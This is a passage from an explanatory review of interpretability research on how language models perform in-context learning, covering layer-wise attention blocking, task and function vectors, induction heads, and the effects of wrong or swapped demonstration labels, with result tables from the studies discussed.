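| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | English and French | About 25 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 30 | Writing Python programs | 19 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, translation quality rose from almost nothing to nearly its maximum as the block moved up only a few layers. Fine-tuning also worked best in early and middle layers when Sia and colleagues trained one layer at a time, without instructions or examples in the prompt. With 400 French-to-English training sentences, the useful layers were mostly 10 to 15. The model seems to identify the task in these layers, so changing a later layer has less effect.

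With attention to the test sentence blocked instead, performance began to recover only when the block started much later, and it often reached its maximum only when the block started a few layers before the end. The model therefore still has a lot of computation to do after it no longer needs the examples.

This also makes it possible to save computation, because the program can stop processing the examples at that point. For a model with n layers, of which the first r process the examples, and k examples about as long as the test input, the saving is roughly

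(n − r)/n × k/(k + 1)

With 32 layers, a cutoff at layer 14 and five examples, the formula gives a saving of 18/32 × 5/6, or 47%. Sia and colleagues report 45% in one place and about 50% in another. The formula is approximate because it counts every token in every layer as the same amount of computation.

The experiment shows that a model can perform the task without attending to the examples after a certain layer. In an ordinary run, later heads may still attend to them and add information that the task doesn't require.

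### Inferring an answer and putting it into words

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, tested whether a model infers an answer before expressing it with the labels in the prompt. In most of their tasks, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They prepared two prompts with different test inputs. One labeled the two classes "true" and "false", and the other labeled the same classes "cat" and "dog".

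Suppose the model answers "true" to the first prompt and "dog" to the second. Tao and colleagues copied the residual stream at the final position from the first run into the second, at one layer. If that vector contains the inferred class but not yet its label, the model should now answer "cat", which means the same as "true" in the second prompt. In Gemma-7B, the result depended on the layer:

| Layer of the swap (of 28) | Usual answer | Likely reason |
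|---|---|---|
| 1 to 17 | "dog" | The copied vector does not yet contain a usable answer |
| 18 to 20 | "cat" | The vector contains the class, and later layers supply the label |
| 21 to 27 | Increasingly "true" | The vector already contains the first prompt's label |

In the middle range, the swap gave the predicted answer at least 70% of the time with nearly all the label sets tested. Larger models also had such a range. With the labels "cat" and "dog", the range was layers 24 to 29 of 46 in Gemma-2-27B and layers 34 to 52 of 80 in Llama-3.1-70B. In Mistral-7B it was layers 15 to 19 of 32, close to the layers where Sun and colleagues found the heads that read the labels.

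The swap also shows that the model fetches the label in a later layer. The copied vector came from a prompt without the word "cat" and replaced everything at the final position, so the model must have obtained "cat" from other positions in the second prompt. Gao and Gao's lookup would produce this result.

Another possible explanation is that the copied vector contains the test input itself and later layers solve the task from the beginning. To check this, Tao and colleagues used a first prompt that demonstrated a different task from the second, such as telling government documents from fiction, but with the same "true" and "false" labels. After the swap, the model often gave the answer to the first prompt's task, so the vector must have contained more than the test input.

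The control gave less consistent results than the main experiment. In Llama-3.1-70B, two of the four alternative tasks did not transfer until layer 40 or 41, whereas the main experiment worked from layer 34. The vector in layers 34 to 39 may therefore not always contain a finished answer. The control is better evidence for two stages than for an exact boundary between them.

Results on news articles with four topics gave a further hint that the vector contains a meaning before it contains a label. After some swaps, the model answered with words such as "science" or "politics", which were not labels in either prompt but were close in meaning to the first prompt's labels "sci/tech" and "world".

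### The same order in letter and list tasks

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, found a similar order in ten simple tasks, such as giving the next letter or the first item in a list. They gave DeepSeek-Coder-7B 15 demonstrations per prompt and 100 prompts per task. At each layer, they measured how clearly the vectors at the final position distinguished the tasks. For two tasks, the measure is

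(V₁ + V₂) / (2D²)

where V₁ and V₂ are the average squared distances of each task's vectors from their own mean, and D is the distance between the two means. If both spreads are 1 and D² is 4, the value is 0.25. A lower value means that prompts for the same task have more similar vectors, relative to the distance between tasks.

The value fell through the early layers and rose again in the later ones. Around the point where it was lowest, the matrix that normally produces the final scores could start to decode the answer. So the model identified the task before it produced the answer in a form that matrix can use.

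Jiang and colleagues also made saliency maps, which suggest why the later layers matter. In the deep layers, the strongest links ran from the test input to the final position. To give the letter after "c", the model has to apply a rule to "c" rather than just copy a label from a demonstration.

The same fall and rise appeared in Mamba, a language model without attention, but not in a randomly initialised transformer. The two stages therefore come from training and don't require attention. The pattern alone can't show that a model uses reader heads, or that its later layers use the separation between tasks. Jiang and colleagues offer some evidence that the later layers do use it, because vectors from the layer with the lowest value were also the best at inducing the task in a prompt without demonstrations.

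### Why translation differs from labelling

The task, the model and the measure all seem to contribute to the difference between Sia and colleagues' results and Gao and Gao's. The measures don't conflict, because blocking attention shows up to which layer the model needs to attend to the examples, while direct contributions show which layers write the scores for the next word. For example, Llama 3.1 8B could stop needing to attend to the example translations at layer 14 and still write the scores for the next French word in its last layers.

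How long the examples are needed also depends heavily on the model. GPT-Neo and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, but in the same translation tasks GPT-Neo needed the examples until about layer 25 (78% of its depth), compared with a cutoff at layer 14 (44%) in Llama. Sia and colleagues could not explain the difference by size or architecture.

The task probably matters because once the model has identified it as translation into French, the words can come from its weights instead of the demonstrations. An arbitrary label such as "foo" has to come from the prompt, even if the model identified the class many layers earlier. The swaps in Llama-3.1-70B fit this explanation, because the model could still fetch "cat" from the prompt after layer 52 of 80, or 65% of its depth.

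Ordinary labels may lie between these cases, since most of the damage from Cho and colleagues' attention cuts came from cuts in the lower half of Llama 3 8B. With a familiar label such as "Positive", the model may rely less on attention to the demonstrations in late layers because it can produce the label from the meaning of the review. But the studies compared here used models of different sizes and cut attention in different ways. A better test would block attention to the demonstrations from each layer onwards in a single model, keeping the texts the same and changing only the labels from ordinary to arbitrary.

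## Does the model look up single demonstrations or form a summary of the task?

It seems to do both, and the balance depends on the task. These two prompts show why:

```
Sentiment                                Capitals

A lovely evening with friends -> foo     France -> Paris
The soup was cold -> bar                 Japan -> Tokyo
We danced until midnight ->              Kenya ->
```

The answer to the sentiment prompt, "foo", is in the prompt, so the model can copy it from the matching demonstration. The capitals prompt doesn't contain its answer, "Nairobi", which the model learned in pretraining. Here the model needs the demonstrations only to identify the task as naming a capital.

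Researchers have proposed two general accounts of in-context learning (ICL), each based on a different kind of task. In the lookup account, the model keeps the demonstrations separate and retrieves labels from those that match the test input. In the summary account, a few attention heads condense all the demonstrations into one description of the task, and later layers apply it to the test input.

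### The case for lookup

Gao and Gao traced a lookup from the demonstrations to the output scores in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters doing two-class labelling. They also report that the attention heads they identified can reproduce the behaviour on their own.

In their circuit, each new demonstration only adds another entry for the model to search. No step fits a rule to the demonstrations, and the model never has to infer that "foo" means "pleasant". Nothing in the circuit resembles gradient descent, the training method that adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its errors, although some researchers have compared ICL to it.

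The best evidence comes from the earlier experiment in which Gao and Gao changed the class of one demonstration's sentence in Qwen3-4B. Patching only the keys at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 of 36 reproduced 2.35 nats of the 2.87-nat drop in the margin, or 82%. Keys only affect which tokens heads attend to, so most of the change in the answer came from heads attending to different labels.

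This evidence covers a narrow kind of task. Gao and Gao exclude instructions, long outputs and prompts that link many classes to labels.

### Extracting and inserting a task vector

The summary account goes back to two studies from 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson introduced task vectors in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). For the capitals task, the method works like this:

1. Run the model on some demonstrations followed by a dummy input, such as "Peru ->".
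2. Save the residual stream at the final arrow in one of the middle layers. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on "Kenya ->" without demonstrations, and replace the residual stream at the arrow in the same layer with the saved vector.

The model should now output "Lima" if the vector contains a finished answer and "Nairobi" if it contains the task. These are some of the results for Pythia-12B.

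| Task | No demonstrations (%) | Inserted vector (%) | Ordinary demonstrations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 7 | 78 | 76 |
| First item in a list | 53 | 98 | 96 |
| Next letter | 15 | 96 | 76 |
| Previous letter | 0 | 24 | 42 |
| Country's capital | 0 | 58 | 82 |

In several tasks, a single vector worked as well as a full set of demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues also extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA-7B, using different demonstrations and a different dummy input each time. The vectors formed a separate cluster for each task, so they depend more on the task than on the particular examples.

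Todd and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from the outputs of individual heads. They averaged each head's output at the final position over many prompts for the same task, then added up the averages of the most important heads:

function vector = Σ (average output of head a on the task)

To find those heads, they shuffled the labels in the demonstrations, so that a prompt might pair France with Tokyo. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correctly labeled prompts. If this raises the probability of the correct answer, "Nairobi", from 0.20 to 0.26, the head's function-vector score for that prompt is 0.06.

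Researchers add the finished vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested such vectors on prompts with shuffled labels. In most of their models, adding the vector restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

An inserted vector's effect on the answer may depend on the layer where it is inserted. Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained task vectors directly instead of extracting them. When a vector was inserted at an early layer, later layers rotated it towards directions that favour the relevant labels. They mostly just rescaled vectors inserted late.

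Inserting a vector is enough to make the model perform a task, but that doesn't mean the model relies on such a vector when it has real demonstrations. The tasks where insertion works are also ones the model already knows from pretraining, so the vector may only need to select an existing ability, which takes much less information than describing a new rule.

### Induction heads against function-vector heads

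Yin and Steinhardt removed heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters to find out which heads the models depend on for an ordinary prompt. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs make up a function vector.

A head's induction score is the average share of its attention that goes to the correct token in a prefix-matching test like Olsson and colleagues'. Heads in the top 2% on each score counted as the type of head that score measures.

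| | Induction heads | Function-vector heads |
|---|---|---|
| Usual depth | Early to middle layers | Slightly deeper |
| First appear in Pythia's training | About step 1,000 of 143,000 | About step 16,000 |
| Few-shot accuracy without them | Lower than with random heads removed | Much lower |
| The same, sparing the top heads of the other type | About as with random heads removed, in models above 1 billion parameters | Still much lower |

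In seven of the 12 models, no head was both a function-vector head and an induction head. In the other five, the two groups overlapped by 5% to 15%. But the function-vector and induction scores are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads rank at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads rank about as high on the function-vector score.

Because the two scores are correlated, removing induction heads also removes some heads with high function-vector scores. This could explain why earlier studies, such as Crosbie and Shutova's, found induction heads so important. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads (last row), removing induction heads no longer caused extra damage in the larger models. In the smallest model, removing either type of head had a similar effect on accuracy, and the gap grew with model size.

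Some of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues also comes from how ICL is measured. They used the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did. Induction heads therefore still help a model continue long texts, even if the model can label examples without most of these heads.

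In the Pythia models, many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and no function-vector heads became induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do both, and that their induction scores may fall as they acquire more functions.

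These results count against the literal induction rule, but they are much weaker evidence against lookup by class. The induction score measures matches between identical tokens, whereas reader heads match sentences that may have no words in common. The function-vector score could also miss reader heads, because a reader head copies "foo" for some test inputs and "bar" for others, and its average output over many prompts is a mixture that favours neither. A head could therefore be essential to the sentiment prompt and still score low on both tests.

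### Rules that one vector cannot carry

Zheng and colleagues compared naming capitals with their task of labelling short random strings 0 and long ones 1. No single demonstration can define the length rule. For example, "wkc -> 0" shows that a three-character string is labelled 0, but not how long a string must be to be labelled 1. In LLaMA-7B, one demonstration raised accuracy on capitals from 0% to 70%, while the model needed more than seven to pass 80% on the string task.

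A task vector from the final position worked well for capitals but left the model near chance for string length. Patching the vectors at the demonstrations' answer tokens instead restored much more of the accuracy. Zheng and colleagues call these local task vectors because each one carries what its own demonstration contributes to the rule.

This table compares the two methods on several rules. The receiving prompts contained only uninformative demonstrations.

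| Rule for answering 1 | Real demonstrations (%) | Average task vector (%) | Local vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| String of a's and b's has more than five characters | 78 | 61 | 66 |
| String of mixed letters has more than five characters | 72 | 56 | 63 |
| Digit is 5 or higher | 64 | 62 | 60 |
| Second number is at least as large as the first (8 demonstrations) | 57 | 51 | 53 |
| The same rule (16 demonstrations) | 71 | 56 | 61 |

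The local vectors did better than the average task vector on every rule except the one about single digits, but they still recovered only part of the benefit of real demonstrations. In the top row, real demonstrations raised accuracy 28 points above chance. The local vectors recovered 16 of those points, and the average task vector recovered 11.

In the capitals task, patching the answer tokens worked best in earlier layers and patching the final position worked best in later ones. The local vectors therefore seem to merge into a single vector as the model processes the prompt. Zheng and colleagues did not see this transition in the string task.

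They also tested whether the local vectors only record the length of each string. Removing the directions that encode length did a lot of damage in early layers but very little in layer 13 of 32. By then, the vectors must hold something more useful to the model than length, although the removal might leave length encoded less directly.

The single vector's failure would be expected if the model looks up demonstrations, because it can't compare a new string with demonstrations that aren't in the prompt. But a single vector would also fail if the model spread its summary over several vectors, so the result rules out only the simplest version of the summary account, in which one vector holds the whole summary.

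*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong et al., 2026) proposes a mathematical reason for the limit. Dong and colleagues conjecture that a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations. It would then act like one blended demonstration, which can't represent a mapping with many independent parts (a high-rank mapping). They predicted that task vectors would fail on such mappings and confirmed this in large language models.

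Two other studies suggest the same. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) conclude from a large-scale comparison that models distribute knowledge of a task over several vectors. *Beyond Task-Level Context* (2026) describes a method for text classification that inserts a separate vector for each class. This method consistently did better than a single vector for the whole task, and on most models its average accuracy was higher than that of ordinary few-shot prompts. But the success of an engineered method is only indirect evidence of what models do by themselves.

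### Adding up rules from single demonstrations

The model forms some summaries in much the same way as it looks up a single demonstration. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct prompts such as "5 -> 8 # 10 -> 13 # 20 ->", where the task is to add the same hidden number k to each input. The test input doesn't reveal k, and the answer, here 23, need not appear in the prompt. The model got 87% right with five demonstrations.

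Hu and colleagues searched for a small set of heads whose outputs, inserted into a prompt without demonstrations, would make the model add the right number. They gave each of the 1,024 heads a weight between 0 and 1 and trained the weights with a penalty that pushed most of them towards zero. This left 33 heads, which together reached 85% accuracy. The 33 heads that scored highest on Todd and colleagues' measure reached 31%, so choosing heads one at a time can miss sets that work well together.

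Most of the 33 heads seem to control the format of the answer. When Hu and colleagues kept the information about k in only three heads, in layers 13 and 15 of 32, and replaced the outputs of the other 30 with averages over all values of k, accuracy was still 79%. In ordinary prompts, averaging out just those three heads cut accuracy from 87% to 43%, while averaging out random sets of three from the 33 almost never made a noticeable difference. This is better evidence for the summary account than insertion alone, because it shows that the model relies on these heads when it has real demonstrations.

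Each of the three heads encodes k in about six dimensions. Four of these dimensions follow waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, so they have the same values for 3 and 13 and identify only the last digit. The other two repeat every 25 and 50 numbers and give the approximate size of k.

A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so Hu and colleagues split it into each token's contribution to trace where this information comes from. The largest contributions came from the label tokens. In a prompt that mixed different rules, each label token contributed its own value minus its input. For example, "8" in "5 -> 8" would contribute +3 and "17" in "10 -> 17" would contribute +7.

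The heads read label tokens, as a lookup would, but they copy a rule instead of a label. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found a similar arrangement in Gemma-2 9B on off-by-one addition. Patching identified one group of heads at the demonstrations' answers and another at the final equals sign, and the second group may write "add one" into the residual stream.

The summary Hu and colleagues describe may be more than a simple average. When all the demonstrations showed the same k, the strengths of their signals were mostly negatively correlated, so when one signal was unusually strong, another tended to be weaker. They interpret this as later demonstrations correcting errors in earlier ones. The causal mask allows that, but a correlation can't show that one signal responds to another.

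For the Gemma-2 models discussed earlier, Wang and colleagues found in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* that function vectors are also approximately sums of signals from single demonstrations. Certain heads produce this kind of summary by reading the information stored at the label tokens together, and the summary doesn't replace that information.

### Separating the type of task from individual pairs

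Kim (2025) argues in *Task Schema and Binding* that models have separate mechanisms for task schemas and bindings. A task schema is the general type of task, such as matching people to sports. A binding is a specific pair, such as Tim and basketball.

To test the schema, Kim patched the output of a late feed-forward block at the final position, about three quarters of the way through the model or later. If the output came from another prompt that matched people to sports, it preserved 113.8% of the demonstrations' effect on average across eight models. If it came from a prompt with a different type of task, it preserved 0.9%. (Values above 100% mean that the patch strengthened the effect.)

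The binding test used two prompts that paired Tim with different sports and then asked about Tim. Kim copied the entire residual stream at the final position from the first prompt to the second. The second prompt's answer changed to the sport from the first prompt in 62% of cases.

Kim calls this a double dissociation, which normally means that one intervention changes only the schema and another changes only the binding. The tests don't establish that, because the residual stream includes everything the feed-forward blocks have written so far, so the binding patch could carry the schema as well. The two success rates also measure different things, a shift in probability in one case and an exact answer in the other.

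Both patches are also applied late in the network. The binding test used layer 22 of 24 in OPT-1.3B, and by then the final position may already hold "basketball" as a finished answer. The schema patch might likewise contain a tendency to name sports, and not an abstract description of the task. The experiments support a distinction between general and specific information, but they don't show that the model uses separate mechanisms for each.

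### Bypass routes

A model can also reach an answer by routes that neither account describes. In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho and colleagues propose three bypasses to explain why cutting the links in their lookup circuit did less damage than they expected:

- **Direct decoding:** The residual stream carries the encoding of the test input straight to the output. The model can then answer from pretrained knowledge, as it does without demonstrations.
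- **Shortcut induction:** The final position copies an answer that the model has already predicted at an earlier colon.
- **Parallel circuits:** Several copies of the lookup run at once in different heads and layers.

Shortcut induction is possible because the model already predicts a label at each demonstration's colon. At a later colon, the model can retrieve this prediction without attending to the label tokens.

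Cho and colleagues tested for this shortcut by cutting the links between colons in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy fell by 0.75 to 1.56 percentage points, depending on how many layers the cut covered. Some random cuts elsewhere in the model lowered accuracy by as much, so the drop is weak evidence for the shortcut.

Direct decoding has better support, at least for ordinary labels. Llama 3 8B scored 50.65% without any demonstrations, compared with 32.50% for random guessing. Direct decoding can't help with the sentiment prompt above, because nothing in the test input points to "foo".

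### More demonstrations

Both accounts can explain why the benefit of extra demonstrations eventually levels off. In a summary, each new example changes the total less. In a lookup, a new example adds little if the prompt already contains similar ones. Cho and colleagues mapped how heads in Llama 3 70B would distribute attention for different test inputs. Adding a second demonstration changed the map considerably, but adding a sixteenth barely changed it.

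The earlier finding by Bertsch and colleagues also fits both accounts. A prompt with 500 demonstrations works nearly as well when each block attends to only two others, but this doesn't show whether the final position selects a few matching demonstrations or pools all of them.

### How training data favours one mechanism

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, produced both mechanisms in the same small architecture by changing only the variety of the training data. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities. The model had to predict the next state without being told which chain had produced the sequence.

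One solution was an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. This works even for a chain the model has never seen. The other solution, which they call a task recognition head, works out which training chain the sequence comes from:

φ = average of λ(previous state, current state) over the sequence
prediction = ψ(current state, φ)

The function λ turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors into φ, a task vector. The last feed-forward block, ψ, uses φ to retrieve the chain's probabilities from the model's weights. When Gibson and colleagues took φ from a sequence produced by one chain and patched it into a sequence from another, the model's predictions followed the first chain's probabilities.

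The number of training chains determined which solution the model learned.

| Training chains | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | To recognise the training chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | An induction head, which task recognition replaces if training continues long enough |
| More than about 7,000 | An induction head, which remains |

The lower threshold depends on which mechanism develops faster. Slowing the induction head's learning roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the model the identity of each chain raised it about tenfold. The upper threshold seems to reflect how many chains the model can store and retrieve. Its value is extrapolated, and another estimate put it at about 5,000.

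The relation between countries and their capitals is like a chain the model has stored, while the link between "foo" and pleasant sentences is like a new chain. This analogy would explain why a large model uses a summary for capitals and looks up demonstrations for "foo", but the experiment didn't test language or classes of text. Even in the small models the division isn't absolute, since a task vector could also handle chains the model had never seen, given a large enough φ and enough training chains.

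### Where the two accounts conflict

For the two prompts at the start of this section, the accounts lead to different predictions.

| Change | If the model looks up labels | If it applies a single summary | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: remove the demonstrations and insert a task vector | It can't retrieve "foo" | It still answers "foo" | Near chance on string length in LLaMA-7B |
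| Sentiment: patch the class stored at a label token | Heads attend to different labels | The description of the task changes | Most of the effect passes through keys in Qwen3-4B |
| Capitals: remove the demonstrations and insert a task vector | It has no pairs to consult | It still answers "Nairobi" | 58% correct in Pythia-12B, against 82% with demonstrations |
| Capitals: use different countries as demonstrations | The retrieved information changes | The summary stays nearly the same | Vectors cluster by task in LLaMA-7B |

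The evidence favours lookup of single demonstrations when the labels are arbitrary, and a summary of the task when the model names countries' capitals. Neither fully explains in-context learning. Copying a label can't produce an answer that is missing from the demonstrations, such as "Nairobi", and a single summary vector performs poorly on rules that take several demonstrations to define.

In both the lookup and summary accounts, label tokens store information from single demonstrations, and heads at the final position read it. The accounts disagree about whether the test input determines which demonstrations those heads read. In a lookup, changing the test input from pleasant to unpleasant should move attention from "foo" to "bar". A summary of the capitals task should be the same whether the test input is Kenya or Peru.

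The disagreement is over tasks that a model could do either way, such as labelling film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". It could copy the label of a similar review, or it could infer that it should name the sentiment and then produce the word from its meaning. Cutting attention to the label tokens can't distinguish these methods, because Hu and colleagues' addition heads attend to the label tokens too. A better test would be to change only the test input and check whether attention moves between the labels, and whether the answer depends on that movement.

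## What happens when labels are wrong, swapped or at odds with their meaning?

Wrong labels help to separate the two methods a model could use for a familiar task such as labelling film reviews. In this prompt, the labels are swapped:

```
Review: The acting is superb and the ending moved me. Sentiment: Negative
Review: A dull script that never comes to life. Sentiment: Positive
Review: I laughed from the first scene to the last. Sentiment:
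```

If the model copies the label of a similar review, it should answer "Negative". If it only infers that it should name the sentiment, it should answer "Positive", as it would with correct labels. Researchers have compared four kinds of labels:

| Labels | Answer the demonstrations support | Answer the words' meaning supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Positive | Positive |
| Random | Neither, on average | Positive |
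| Swapped (or "flipped") | Negative | Positive |
| Arbitrary | Foo | Neither |

Random labels contain no consistent information, so a model that has learned what "Positive" means can ignore them and still do well. Swapped labels are consistent but contradict what the words mean.

### Random and swapped labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters. They gave the models 16 demonstrations per prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones. For nearly all the models, scores fell by no more than 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks.

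Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the demonstrations' texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered it by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

Some of the models barely beat guessing on many of the classification datasets even with correct labels, so their scores had little room to fall. The result also holds less well when every label is wrong. This lowered GPT-J's classification score by nearly 10 points, although the model still did better than without demonstrations.

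In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested swapped labels with 16 demonstrations per class. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the swapped labels should score well below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with swapped ones. Google's PaLM models, with up to 540 billion parameters, fell as low as 31%. Small models mostly stayed at or above 50%.

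Wei and colleagues concluded that models gain the ability to override the meaning of labels as they get larger. However, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 never fell significantly below 50% accuracy, and they counted it as a "small" model because it behaved like one. They also did not know the size of text-davinci-002. PaLM gives better evidence for an effect of size because its three versions had the same training data. Still, size alone can't explain the differences between model families.

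*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models also usually did significantly worse with swapped labels. Models can therefore be sensitive to the labels without fully following them.

### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, explain these results by distinguishing two abilities. Task recognition is working out from the demonstrations which known task to perform. Task learning is picking up a new link between inputs and labels. A model that relies only on task recognition uses the texts and the labels but not which label goes with which text:

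p(answer | test input, text–label pairs) = p(answer | test input, texts, labels)

Pan and colleagues measured task recognition with random labels and task learning with arbitrary ones, such as numbers. Because even "0" has a somewhat negative meaning, they reassigned the numbers to classes for each prompt. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 datasets.

Accuracy with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about ten points with eight demonstrations. When labels were arbitrary, more demonstrations helped small models little but large ones considerably. The largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B, given 16 demonstrations, did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ordinary ones.

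This explains much of the puzzle, because small models mostly recognise the task, so the pairing of texts and labels has little effect on them, while large models also learn from the pairing. The comparison is imperfect, since the prompts with arbitrary labels also omitted the task description. Pan and colleagues also point out that a model might learn a new mapping by connecting it to concepts it already has. Gao and Gao's experiments with word parity support this, since their models could link new labels only to classes they already represented.

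Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that ICL performance was worse when the competition was stronger.

### Heads that copy wrong labels

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) examined how models process wrong labels internally. It used 14 classification datasets and up to 40 demonstrations, with every text in a class given the same wrong label. On datasets with more than two classes, GPT-J increasingly chose the wrong label that the demonstrations supported, so it was following them and not just making random errors.

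To see when this happened, they decoded an answer from the final position after each layer, which is equivalent to zeroing the output of all later layers. In GPT-J, accuracy with correct and wrong labels diverged around layer 13 or 14 of 28 on nearly every dataset. This table shows accuracy with wrong labels, corrected for each model's bias towards particular labels.

| Model and layers zeroed | Full model (%) | Late layers zeroed (%) | Only their attention zeroed (%) | Only their feed-forward blocks zeroed (%) |
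|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, after 30 of 48 | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-J, after 16 of 28 | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-NeoX, after 32 of 44 | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

Halawi and colleagues call it overthinking when later layers make the answer worse. The effect is clear in GPT-J, where late attention heads cause nearly all of it. In GPT-NeoX, the differences are smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points. Even in GPT-J, zeroing the late layers only reduces the gap between correct and wrong labels from 28 points to 16, so more than half of the gap has formed by layer 16.

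To find the heads responsible, they gave each head a score:

score = attention on labels of the matching class − (attention on other labels) / (number of labels − 1)

Suppose there are three possible labels and the test input is a vegetable. If a head puts 0.5 of its attention on the labels after other plants and 0.2 on the remaining labels, its score is 0.5 − 0.2/2, or 0.4. A high score means that the head attends to demonstrations of the same class as the test input, whether or not their labels are correct.

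Halawi and colleagues removed the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, which reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong labels by an average of 38.9%. Accuracy with correct labels fell only slightly. Removing five random heads had little effect. The team had selected the high-scoring heads on a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals, so the heads' role carries over to other tasks.

Halawi and colleagues call these "false induction heads", but they work like Gao and Gao's readers, which find matching demonstrations and copy their labels. Their answers are false only because the labels are false. Removing them may do little harm when the labels are correct because the model can also answer from the meaning of the words. In a further test that fits this explanation, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in the film reviews, and the early layers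 no longer gave better-than-chance answers under misleading demonstrations. The correct early answers therefore seem to depend on what the labels mean. Liu's prompts with a single wrong label, described earlier, showed the same change from a correct answer to a wrong one.

### How a label can weaken the text before it

As described earlier, attention heads copy a text's representation into its label token whether or not the label is correct. But in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho and colleagues found that the label affects how easily the text's class can be recognised from that token. A classifier trained on the colons before the labels did better on correct label tokens than on the colons, and worse on wrong label tokens.

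Cho and colleagues attribute this to the label and the text sharing some directions in the vector. Suppose a hostile review adds −1 along a sentiment direction, "Negative" adds −0.5 and "Positive" adds +0.5. The total is −1.5 with the correct label but only −0.5 with the wrong one. A later head that matches hostile reviews would match the wrongly labelled one less strongly, so that demonstration would contribute less to the answer.

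This could explain why a few wrong labels do little damage. It would not protect a model from wrong labels whose meaning has nothing to do with the text, because those labels would not overlap with the text's class. Cho and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that larger models are more sensitive to wrong labels because their longer vectors leave more room to keep the two kinds of information apart.

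### One wrong demonstration among several

When a model can't fall back on the meaning of the labels, even one wrong demonstration can do a lot of damage. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested this with two tasks. In one, the model had to infer an arithmetic operation:

```
5 ? 3 = 8
6 ? 2 = 12
7 ? 4 = 11
1 ? 8 = 9
9 ? 2 =
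```

Three lines show addition and the second shows multiplication, so the best answer is 11. In the other task, the model had to learn the meanings of made-up words for colours and objects.

In tests of two Qwen3 models and two Llama 3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, changing a single demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. Accuracy still fell when seven demonstrations were correct and one was wrong. In the arithmetic task, 81% of the new errors in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B followed the rule in the wrong demonstration.

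Jiao and colleagues divide the process into two phases. Probes could detect both the correct and the wrong rule from the early and middle layers onwards, but neither had a substantial probability as an answer until the late layers. They then looked for heads involved in each phase:

- **Vulnerability heads**, mostly in early and middle layers, attend strongly to certain demonstrations, and their outputs change a lot when one of those demonstrations is wrong. They help to create the conflict.
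- **Susceptible heads**, mostly in late layers, favour the correct rule much less when one demonstration is wrong. They contribute to resolving the conflict incorrectly.

The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the arithmetic task, with one wrong demonstration, after removing ten heads.

| Model | Vulnerability heads removed (%) | Susceptible heads removed (%) | Random heads removed (%) |
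|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +8.5 | +8.2 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.6 | +1.9 | −4.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +8.2 | +1.3 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.0 | +1.4 | −4.9 |

Removing eight vulnerability heads from Llama-3.2-3B produced the largest gain in the study, 11.1%. The gains are relative, so an 8% improvement on an accuracy of 50% would be only 4 points. The heads contribute to the problem but account for little of it in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

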